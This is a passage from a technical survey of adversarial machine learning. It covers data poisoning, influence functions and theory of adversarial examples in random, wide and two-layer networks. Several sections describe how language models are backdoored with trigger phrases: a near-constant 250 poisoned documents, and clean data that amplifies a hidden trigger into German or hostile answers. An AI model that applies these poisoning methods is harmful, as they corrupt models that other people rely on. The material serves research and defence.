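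*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied the same idea to an SVM. The SVM's optimality conditions divide the training points by their score for the correct class. Points scoring above 1 have no effect on the boundary, points below 1 have the maximum weight C, and points at exactly 1 have a weight between 0 and C. As long as no point changes group, the solution changes smoothly as the attack point moves, and a formula gives the direction that raises the loss on held-out data fastest. Biggio and his co-authors moved the attack point a small step in that direction, solved the SVM again and repeated. They describe the result as a good local maximum, since the attacker's objective is also not convex in this case.

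They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the examples they show, adding one attack image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than adding a single mislabelled digit did. However, the training set was tiny and the results varied a lot between runs.

A neural network has no such formula. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual substitute, back-gradient descent, which approximates the poison's effect without solving the training problem explicitly. Lu et al. made the search for poisoned points more practical by generating tens of thousands at once, whereas most earlier methods generated them one at a time.

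### The first-order effect of one point

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training point were added or removed, without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool from statistics to modern machine learning. For a model trained on n points, the estimated change in the weights from adding a point z is

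−(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the new point's loss with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how strongly the existing data resist a change in each direction. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the loss at a test input gives the estimated effect on that input.

If the attacker in the line-fitting example chooses x = 3, the new point is (3, −3). With a loss of ½(y − βx)², H is the average of x² over the ten clean points, which is 1. With the current slope of 1, the prediction at x = 3 is 3, so the residual is −6 and the gradient is 18. The estimated change in slope is −18/10 = −1.8, which would make the slope −0.8. Refitting the line with the new point included gives a slope of (10 − 9)/(10 + 9) = 1/19, or about 0.05.

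The estimate gets the direction right but goes almost twice as far as it should, because it uses the resistance of the ten old points and leaves out that of the new one. The old points contribute 10 to the sum of x², and the new point contributes 9. A point's share of this sum is its leverage, h, which here is 9/19 ≈ 0.47. The exact change is

(1 − h) × (first-order estimate) = (10/19) × (−1.8) ≈ −0.95

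Removing the point produces the opposite error. Starting from all eleven points, the first-order estimate of the rise in slope is 0.50, but the actual rise is 0.95. Someone using influence functions to look for poison would therefore underestimate the effect of the points with the most leverage. With 1,000 clean points instead of ten, the point's leverage falls below 0.01, and the estimated and true slopes are both about 0.982.

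Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched retraining for logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits. For an SVM, the plain formula greatly overestimated the effects, because the SVM's loss has a kink where the score equals 1 and its second derivative doesn't show how close a point is to the kink. When they calculated the influence with a slightly smoothed loss, the correlation with retraining was 0.95.

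### A convex layer on a frozen network

Koh and Liang's best-known attack was on the deep network Inception v3, but they froze every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each image into a fixed list of features, and training the last layer on these features is logistic regression, which is a convex problem.

The task was to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each, and the model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, Koh and Liang looked for a change to the training data that would make the model misclassify that image. Altering one training image was enough for 57% of them, two for 77%, and ten for all but one. The method is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 attack on SVMs, which had needed obvious changes to its training images.

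These changes were too small for an attacker to deliver in an ordinary image file, because rounding to 256 brightness levels would erase them. They had a large effect because the deep network amplified them. Measured in pixels, each altered image moved by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and its class average, but measured in features, it moved by about the full typical distance. The attack exploits the frozen network's sensitivity to small input changes, as test-time attacks do, and the attacker's ability to calculate how the convex layer will respond to the changed features.

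In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) succeeded in all 1,099 trials on the same task by adding a single image to the training data. They altered an image of one class so that its features nearly matched those of a target image from the other class, although a person would still give the altered image its original label. To classify the altered image correctly, the last layer had to move its boundary, which put the target in the altered image's class as well. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, while test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

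The perfect success rate is partly due to the setup. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues note that one should not generally expect 100% success.

### When the features can change

The same strategy worked much less well when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10. With one poisoned image, the direction of the final boundary hardly changed. The early layers instead moved the poisoned frog's features back among those of the other frogs, so classifying it correctly did not require moving the boundary towards the target, an aeroplane. The attack reached success rates of up to 60%, but only with about 50 poisoned images and an additional technique for tying them to the target.

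This effect comes from feature learning, and no model with fixed features can reproduce it. However, the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the network, dataset and number of classes. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) gives a closer comparison, between training only a linear last layer and training the whole network from the same starting weights. An attack meant to lower overall accuracy reduced it from 94.8% to 19.9% when only the last layer was trained, but from 95.2% to 68.8% when the whole network was. The figures for a second task were almost the same.

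Even the success of attacks on frozen or lightly retrained networks depends on details of training. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced the attack by Shafahi and colleagues with a success rate of 92%. When they added randomly flipped and cropped images to training, which is standard practice, the rate fell to 51%. The same change reduced another attack's success rate from 88% to 19%. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) reports that attacks designed for frozen features usually fail when the victim trains a network from scratch, although it says a later method, Gradient Matching, made great progress.

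So the convex analysis reliably describes a last layer trained on top of a frozen network, which is a common way to build a classifier from limited data. It overestimates what a few poisoned images can do to a network trained in full. Such a network isn't necessarily safe, though, because this limit applies only to particular attacks, and an attacker who accounts for the changing features may do better.

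### What influence estimates measure in deep networks

Koh and Liang also tried influence functions on a small convolutional network, training all 2,616 of its weights. The correlation with retraining was still 0.86. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that the correlation is often much weaker in other cases. On handwritten digits, a similar network had a correlation of 0.95 for the test image with the highest loss, but ResNet-50, a much deeper network, had 0.24. For two images chosen at random from ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15.

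Weight decay often made the estimates much more accurate. For a tiny network trained on the Iris dataset, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. This fits the convex theory, since its penalty makes the loss curve upwards more strongly in every direction. But weight decay does not always help, as two VGG networks on CIFAR-10 gave better estimates without it.

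Part of the ImageNet failure may come from the test. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

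- Training from scratch can reach a different solution from training that continues from the current weights.
- The calculation usually adds damping, an extra penalty that keeps the weights near their current values.
- Training normally stops before reaching a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- For a large network, software can only approximate H⁻¹.

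In the line-fitting example, the straight-line approximation is the only source of error, and leverage gives the error's exact size. In the deep networks, Bae and colleagues found that the first three parts of the error dominated, with the other two usually at least ten times smaller. The simple model therefore explains an error that matters little when one removes a single example from a deep network, but matters more for groups of examples. Adding three points at (3, −3) instead of one gives an estimated slope of −4.4, while the true slope is −0.46. Bae and colleagues also saw the straight-line error rise sharply as they removed more examples.

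They then identified a quantity that influence functions do estimate well, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the result of raising the loss on one example while keeping the weights and the predictions on the training data close to their current values. The table shows how the estimated changes in test loss on handwritten digits correlated with the actual changes, measured in three ways.

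| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only about 20 removals, so the first two columns are noisy, but the last column clearly differs from them. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining without the removed examples. That estimate is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but much less useful for planning a poisoning attack unless the victim continues training from weights the attacker knows.

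The same uncertainty affects language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every example of a grammatical construction or a fact from a training set. They trained models with and without those examples to check that the models had learned the construction or fact from them, then tested whether influence functions identified the removed examples. The highest-ranked text was relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. A defender could therefore use influence scores to decide what to inspect first, but not to establish which documents caused a behaviour.

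### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Many poisoning attacks aim to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers have usually measured such attacks by the share of the training data they poison. If an attack's success depends on that share, large models are better protected, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned examples.

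A linear model shows when this is right. Give the model an extra input that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, with its own weight v. Suppose the clean data have already settled the other weights, and that the n poisoned examples ask for an output that is higher by T. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so v has no effect on their loss. Training then chooses v to minimise

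n(T − v)² + λv²

where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The solution is

v = T · n / (n + λ)

If λ is fixed, the attack's effect depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With λ = 100, 100 poisoned examples produce half of the intended effect and 250 produce 71%, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion.

But training objectives often average the loss over the N training examples and add a penalty of fixed strength k. That is the same as setting λ = kN, and the solution becomes

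v = T · s / (s + k)

where s = n/N is the share of poisoned examples. With k = 0.001, 250 poisoned examples among 10,000 produce 96% of the effect, and 250 among a million produce only 20%.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested data poisoning on 72 language models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

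In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more data, so they could have offset the dilution of the poisoned examples by learning better from few examples. To separate the effects of model size and data, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which again made little difference. They also tested fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most.

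The results match the formula with a fixed penalty, but the likely reason is how language models train. They usually train on each document about once and stop well before reaching a minimum. If each poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap between v and T, v reaches 63% of T after 100 poisoned examples and 92% after 250. The number of clean examples in between doesn't matter, because a clean example's gradient with respect to v is zero.

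In this simple model, clean training weakens the backdoor only through weight decay. If decay shrinks v by a millionth at each step, 37% of v remains after a million clean steps. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In a real language model, the trigger consists of ordinary words or characters, which share weights with everything else, so clean text can also overwrite the backdoor directly.

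Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few simple behaviours and did not show that a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model safe to use. A constant number of poisoned examples may not suffice for other kinds of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites earlier work on training from human preferences, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every request.

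### When clean data strengthens the poison

In experiments published in November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found cases in which poisoned examples did almost nothing until the researchers added clean ones.

In the simplest experiment, they trained a small network on handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and were mislabelled as 7. They then added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training. The network classified 9.8% of these images as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the effect depended on which digits were added.

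Language models behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues asked a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The copy never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

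The one-weight formula cannot produce this result, because it assumes that the clean data have already settled the other weights. Clarke and colleagues drop that assumption. In their regression, all poisoned examples contain both the trigger and a feature of the task, such as being a list of numbers, and training can attribute the unusual behaviour to either. Let u be the part it attributes to the task and v the part it attributes to the trigger. With n poisoned and m clean examples, training minimises

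n(T − u − v)² + q·m·u² + a·u² + c·v²

The number q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The last two terms are the penalty. Clarke and colleagues assume that the network represents the task much more strongly than a mere name, so a small change in the task weight is enough to alter the output, and a is much smaller than c. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

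v/T = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m))

With the paper's illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with n = 5,000 and q = 1, v is 3% of T when there is no clean data, because attributing the behaviour to the task incurs a smaller penalty than attributing it to the trigger. With 100,000 clean examples, v is 76% of T, because those examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation.

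As the clean data grow without limit, the formula approaches n/(n + c), which is the one-weight result with c in place of λ. This may reconcile the two sets of experiments. Training a language model from scratch always involves an enormous amount of clean text, so adding more changes little, but fine-tuning on a narrow task may involve very little clean data of the same kind, so adding some can make a large difference.

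The formula's limit also explains why a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed. With n = 500, no amount of clean data raises v above 25% of T. In the experiments with German, the effect required about 500 poisoned lists, even with 100,000 clean ones. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions, which corresponds to q near 0, removed the effect.

If the penalty grows with the amount of data, adding clean examples first helps the attacker and then hurts. Suppose c is 1% of the total number of examples and a is a thirtieth of c. With 5,000 poisoned examples, v is 3% of T when there are no clean examples, 96% when there are 5,000, and 50% when there are 495,000. Clarke and colleagues also saw the German answers become rarer again at very low shares of poison. They link the fall to training batches that contain less than one poisoned example on average, which their regression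 does not represent.

They also looked for the mechanism inside the network. If the regression is right, training on poison alone should shift the model's internal state slightly towards German on every prompt, and training on the mixture should shift it strongly for Michael only. Both patterns appeared. Poison alone shifted the state towards German by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, too little to change the answers. The mixture shifted it by 600 for Michael, while the change for other names was nearly perpendicular to the German direction. This supports the regression better than a matching curve does, because the prediction could have failed, though the detailed measurements come from only two fine-tuned models.

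The regression predicts that poison alone never works, however much there is, but another model, Gemma, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without clean data. The result also depended on the training algorithm, which a formula for the minimum cannot account for. Gemma never answered in German when it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

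A defender who tests suspicious data by training a model on it alone may see little or none of the harm it would cause when mixed with clean data. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned examples showed cheating on a task, each with an instruction that asked for it. When given that instruction, a model trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

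## Random, very wide and two-layer networks

Unlike a deep network, a linear classifier responds to every input with the same slope. Networks with random weights, extremely wide layers, or only two layers of weights are nonlinear in their inputs but still simple enough to prove theorems about. Most of the theorems concern ReLU networks, whose units compute max(0, ·).

### One step on a random network

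The first case is a random linear function w·x in d dimensions, where w has length 1 and x has length √d, so that a typical coordinate of x has size 1. The score w·x could be as large as √d, but a random w is nearly perpendicular to x, so the score's typical size is only 1. A perturbation of length |w·x| along w brings the score to zero. This length is typically about 1/√d of the input's length, with a median of 1.2% for d = 3,072.

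Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that random ReLU networks are about as easy to fool if each layer is much narrower than the one before. With suitably scaled weights, the output rarely exceeds √(ln d), and the gradient's length stays above some constant throughout a ball around the input. The output must therefore cross zero if the input follows the gradient for a distance proportional to √(ln d). The gradient stays long because many units in each layer remain active, and even a modest share of them can move the values of the much narrower next layer in every direction.

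This proof allows the attacker many small steps. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough for

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

where the k weight vectors wⱼ are random with length about 1 and each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random. Both the output and its gradient have a typical size of about 0.7, so the linear formula again gives a step of length about 1. The formula is accurate if the gradient barely changes along the way, and it changes only when a unit switches on or off. For a fixed step of length 1 perpendicular to an input with 3,072 coordinates, each unit switches with a probability of about 0.6%. The gradient then changes by about 11% of its length, too little to prevent the output from changing sign.

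The attacker chooses the step after seeing the weights, so the proof must show that the gradient is stable for every short step at once. The proof works when the number of units is somewhat larger than d but not exponentially large. In simulations, a single gradient step could change the output's sign for all sampled inputs once the dimension and the width both exceeded about 50. This also held for networks with up to six hidden layers, although the deeper ones had to be larger. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to activation functions other than max(0, ·).

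Bubeck and colleagues note that the direction Σ aⱼwⱼ, which does not depend on the input, also works as an attack. About half the units are active at any input, so this direction has a cosine of about 0.71 with every gradient, and an attacker needs a step about 1.4 times as long as one along the gradient. A step in this direction moves the output the same way at nearly every input, so it can change the answers in only one of the two predicted classes, as with a universal perturbation of a binary support vector machine (SVM).

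### Narrow layers and depth

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to random ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. It proved that such a network closely resembles a random linear function in a large ball around the input. This is the strongest theoretical support for the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

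The narrowest layer limits the radius of that ball to the square root of its width, up to logarithmic factors, so the radius is about 10 for a layer of 100 units and 100 for a layer of 10,000. The ball is smaller for narrow layers because each unit that switches changes a larger share of the gradient. Narrow layers also make the proof possible. Bartlett and colleagues show that a property holds everywhere in a ball by checking it on a fine grid, whose size grows exponentially with the dimension. After a narrow layer, the image of the ball has only as many dimensions as that layer has units, so a much smaller grid is enough.

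The theorem's proof requires the narrowest layer to have more units than the logarithm of the largest width, raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. No real network comes close to meeting this requirement. But simulations by Bubeck and colleagues found the effect at widths of about 50, so the requirement probably reflects the method of proof rather than how networks behave.

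Some limit on depth is necessary, however. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can be almost constant, which leaves no change of sign for an attacker to find. Each wide random layer turns a cosine of u between two inputs into

(√(1 − u²) + u(π − arccos u)) / π

The cosine between the representations of two perpendicular inputs is 0.32 after one layer, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. After enough layers, any two inputs of the same length have nearly identical representations. This makes the network robust but useless, because it cannot classify inputs.

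### From random to trained networks

The theorems so far give upper bounds on the smallest successful perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) proves a matching lower bound for networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. With high probability, changing the sign of the output takes a perturbation of at least about 1/√d of the input's size, up to logarithmic factors, in the L1, L2 or max norm. An input can usually move a constant fraction of its length in a direction fixed in advance without crossing a decision boundary. Random networks therefore show the same gap between random and chosen perturbations as linear classifiers do.

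Architecture affects the lower bound through pooling, which merges neighbouring pixels. If a network reduces a 32 × 32 image to an 8 × 8 grid before its final layers, the guaranteed distance is a quarter as long.

De Palma and colleagues then trained residual networks to separate odd from even digits and to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five classes. They compared the median L1 distance to the decision boundary with that of untrained networks of the same design. Training made little difference for digits, but it shortened the distance for photographs by a factor of roughly three. The networks trained on photographs had also overfitted, with accuracy 16.3 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, so they may have relied on noise-like patterns.

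Daniely and Schacham ran a smaller test on networks with two to eight layers, also trained on odd and even digits. They scaled each image to a length of 28. For most images, gradient descent found a change of at most a few units that fooled the network. For a random network, the change needed would typically be about 1 unit.

The random model therefore predicts the size of perturbations on trained networks to within a small factor, but this agreement is weak evidence about why those networks are vulnerable. De Palma and colleagues cite proofs that, for certain input distributions, perturbations of this relative size fool any classifier with a non-negligible error rate. In those cases, the geometry of the inputs explains the vulnerability.

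Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour of their random starting weights. Measurements by Szymkowiak and colleagues suggest that they mostly do not, since training greatly shortened the distance over which a linear prediction held. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that their theorem also holds for random convolutional networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies these networks, but a result about random networks would still not explain the effect of training.

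### Very wide networks as kernel machines

One way to include training is to make the network so wide that its weights barely move. If training changes the weights θ by a small amount Δ, the output at x changes by about ∇f(x)·Δ, where the gradient is with respect to the weights. This gradient acts as a list of features of x. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two such lists:

K(x, z) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(z)

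In general, the kernel changes as the weights do. Take a network with m units, f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx), in which every wᵢ starts at 1 and half of the aᵢ start at 1 and half at −1. The initial output is zero. Suppose we use very small gradient steps to fit a single example, x = 1 with correct output 1. The kernel value K(1, 1) starts at 2 and ends at

2√(1 + 1/m)

With two units it rises to 2.45. With 10,000 units it rises only to 2.0001, because each weight has to change by only about 0.5%. In the limit of infinite width, with suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, the kernel stays fixed. Training on the squared error then has a closed-form solution. After time t, starting from an output of zero, the network computes

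fₜ(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηtK(X, X))) Y

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels, I is the identity matrix and η is the learning rate.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this formula to attack networks without looking at their weights. For a network with one output and a label y of +1 or −1, the attack is

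x − yε · sign(∇ₓfₜ(x))

This attack applies the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to the kernel formula. An attacker needs to know the network's architecture, training data and training time, but does not have to train a surrogate.

Tsilivis and Kempe tried the kernel attack on wide two-layer networks trained with a small learning rate on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes. The gradients from the kernel formula stayed closely aligned with the networks' own gradients throughout training. The attack reduced accuracy about as much as a direct attack did, eventually to 0%. Attacks computed on linear surrogates have done far worse against deep networks, but Tsilivis and Kempe chose networks to which the kernel formula should apply. They say the attack still needs a thorough study across architectures and datasets.

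### Which features a wide network learns first

The formula also separates the trained function into parts, one for each eigenvector of the matrix K(X, X). At time t, the part with eigenvalue λ has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−ηλt) of its final size. When ηt is 0.3, a part with eigenvalue 10 has reached 95% of its final size, and a part with eigenvalue 0.1 has reached 3%.

Tsilivis and Kempe treated each part as a feature and measured how well it classified images on its own, with and without an FGSM attack. Parts with large eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many parts with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label well on clean images but failed under attack, and their gradients looked like noise. A very wide network therefore learns mostly robust features first and then adds useful but fragile ones, which explains why robustness can fall while clean accuracy is still rising.

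This resembles the Gaussian model with one strong feature and many weak ones, but that model's remedy of discarding the weak features did not work here. When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the robust parts of a kernel machine, they could not get useful accuracy without losing robustness.

### When to stop training

If the fragile parts come last, stopping early should help. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved this for regression, where the network predicts a number from noisy examples. They measure adversarial risk as the average squared error after an attacker moves each test input by up to a distance r. The best rate any method can guarantee with n examples is proportional to

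r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

where s measures the smoothness of the true function. The first term remains even with unlimited data, because the true function itself can change over the distance r. The second comes from learning with limited data. A very wide network achieves this rate if s exceeds d/2 and training stops at a time proportional to n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). With one input, s = 1 and 1,000 examples, the stopping time is proportional to 100.

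If training continues until the network fits every noisy example exactly, the adversarial risk instead grows without limit as data accumulate. The attacker can move a test input to the nearby training example with the largest error. Suppose 10,000 inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and r = 0.05. About 1,000 training points are then within reach of a typical input, and the largest upward error among them is about 3.2 standard deviations, or nearly 1. The same argument applies to any method that fits noisy data exactly, not just neural networks.

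However, the growth is very slow. Hou and colleagues' lower bound is proportional to the logarithm of nr^d. In the example, a hundred times as much data raises the largest error only from about 3.2 to 4.4 standard deviations. Their theorem guarantees harm only after a training time of n^(6/d + 1), which is 10²¹ in the one-dimensional example with 1,000 points.

Their experiments used a synthetic dataset with one input, another with five and a medical dataset with ten. In all three, the error under attack first fell and then rose as training continued. It rose sharply with one input and levelled off at a high value with more. The curves without an attack had the same shape, so the experiments partly show ordinary overfitting. A case with a modified kernel separates ordinary overfitting from vulnerability to attack. Its exact fit has narrow spikes at the training points, so its average error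 still goes to zero as data accumulate, but an attacker can move inputs onto the spikes. Fitting noisy data exactly can therefore do harm under attack even when it does none on new inputs, which limits the lesson Belkin and colleagues drew from kernel machines that did well despite fitting corrupted labels.

Hou and colleagues state that their results depend on infinite width and a fixed input dimension, and they leave feature learning to later work. The results also concern noisy numerical targets. The argument about large errors does not apply if the labels contain no noise, so it does not explain the fragility of deep image classifiers trained on almost perfectly labelled data.

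### A training bias towards fragile networks

Results on two-layer networks show that training can produce a fragile classifier even when the labels are perfect and a robust network of the same kind exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from a known fact about gradient descent. Under the logistic loss, larger scores always reduce the loss, so the weights keep growing, but their direction settles. Once the training loss is low enough, descent with infinitesimal steps approaches a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions of this problem:

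minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

For a linear classifier, this is an SVM that fits all its training data, and small weights mean a large distance to the boundary. In a two-layer network, small weights can instead make that distance small.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d perpendicular inputs, half labelled +1 and half −1. Let d = 100, and let input i have the value 10 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. Both networks below have one unit per input. Each unit adds to the output if its input's label is +1 and subtracts from it if the label is −1.

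In the robust network, unit j computes max(0, 0.2xⱼ − 1). It outputs 1 on its own training input and 0 on all the others, where the value inside the brackets is −1. No perturbation shorter than 5 can change a label. In the fragile network, unit j computes max(0, 0.1xⱼ). Its outputs on the training inputs are the same, but the value inside the brackets is now 0 on the other inputs, so any increase in xⱼ switches the unit on. If an attacker adds 0.4 to each of the 50 coordinates that belong to negative inputs, each of their units outputs 0.04. Together they subtract 2, so a positive input's score falls from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2.83, and half of it reaches the decision boundary.

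Minimising the weights favours the fragile network because it needs no bias terms. We can rescale the two layers of each unit without changing the function. With the best rescaling, the squared weights and biases add up to 0.2 per unit in the fragile network and 2.04 in the robust one. Merging all the fragile units of one class into a single unit reduces the total further and leaves the network just as easy to fool.

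The theorem shows that the example is typical for nearly perpendicular training inputs of equal length. When both labels are common, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/m) changes the network's predicted label on all m training inputs. The perturbation points along Σ yᵢxᵢ, with its sign depending on the input's label, and it works on every two-layer ReLU network that training might reach. It is therefore universal up to sign, and transferable.

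The proof requires fewer examples than input dimensions, but the effect also appears with larger datasets. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs with random labels, where d is the input dimension. One perturbation, much shorter than √d, changed the network's label for every example with nearly the smallest margin, a group that included at least 92% of examples. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

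### Clusters and new inputs

The theorem by Vardi and colleagues covers only training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. If the training data include somewhat more than k examples, the trained network classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But when both labels are common among the clusters, an attacker can change almost all of its answers with a perturbation proportional to √(d/k). A two-layer network with one unit per cluster could withstand perturbations of up to √d/8.

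A linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the cluster centres, each given the sign of its label, is fragile because it responds to changes along all k centres at once, so many small changes add up. The trained ReLU network could respond to only one cluster at a time, as the robust network does, but Frei and colleagues proved that it remains sensitive to all k directions. In this case, training gives a nonlinear network the same weakness that the linear explanation describes.

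This cause also differs from those in the Gaussian model, where robustness requires more data or reduces clean accuracy. Here a network can be both accurate and robust, but gradient descent does not find one even with a larger training set. When the clusters are tight, even a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust.

The theorem's conditions are strict for realistic sizes. With 3,072 inputs, exactly perpendicular cluster centres and a cluster radius of only about 1, the conditions allow at most nine clusters. The theorem also describes the limit of very long training. To approach that limit, Vardi and colleagues had to keep increasing the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than the loss at which training normally stops.

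### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clustered data and gradient training but replaced max(0, ·) with a rescaled power of it. They found that the trained network could then be accurate and robust. Units with the ordinary activation tend to align with an average of a class's clusters, but a higher power makes each unit respond much more strongly to the cluster it is already most aligned with, so training tends to align it with that one cluster.

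The example with 100 perpendicular inputs shows why this helps. If each unit computes the cube of max(0, 0.1xⱼ), its output on its own input is still 1. The attack that adds 0.4 to 50 coordinates now makes each negative unit output only 0.000064, so these small changes add up to only 0.0032. The shortest successful perturbation has length 7.07, half the distance between two inputs.

Cubing the units does not have this effect if their directions stay random. Suppose a network has a very large number of random cubed units, and training adjusts only the output weights, choosing the smallest weights that fit the examples. Each input then activates about half of the units, and many small changes add up again. The table compares the four networks for inputs of length √d.

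| Network | Shortest successful perturbation, d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one unit per input, no bias | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| ReLU, one unit per input, with bias | 5 | 50 |
| Cubed, one unit per input | 7.1 | 71 |
| Cubed, fixed random units | about 3 | about 3 |

A model with fixed features would therefore miss most of the benefit of changing the activation. That benefit depends on feature learning, which aligns units with individual clusters. But feature learning alone does not make a network robust, because the fragile networks in Frei and colleagues' theorem also learn their features.

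### How the kernel moves in real training

Tsilivis and Kempe measured feature learning directly by tracking the tangent kernel of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Under ordinary training, the kernel changed direction quickly at first and then more slowly, and its size kept growing. Under adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), the kernel moved further from its starting point but nearly stopped changing after a few passes through the data. By the end, it was orders of magnitude smaller than the kernel from ordinary training and had more of its weight in its 20 largest eigenvalues.

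In fixed kernels, the features with the largest eigenvalues tend to be robust. The measurements thus suggest that adversarial training both finds new robust features and relies on them more, whereas a fixed kernel can only reweight the features it started with. But because the kernel stops changing early, a fixed-kernel theory might describe the later part of adversarial training if it uses the kernel from after those first few passes.

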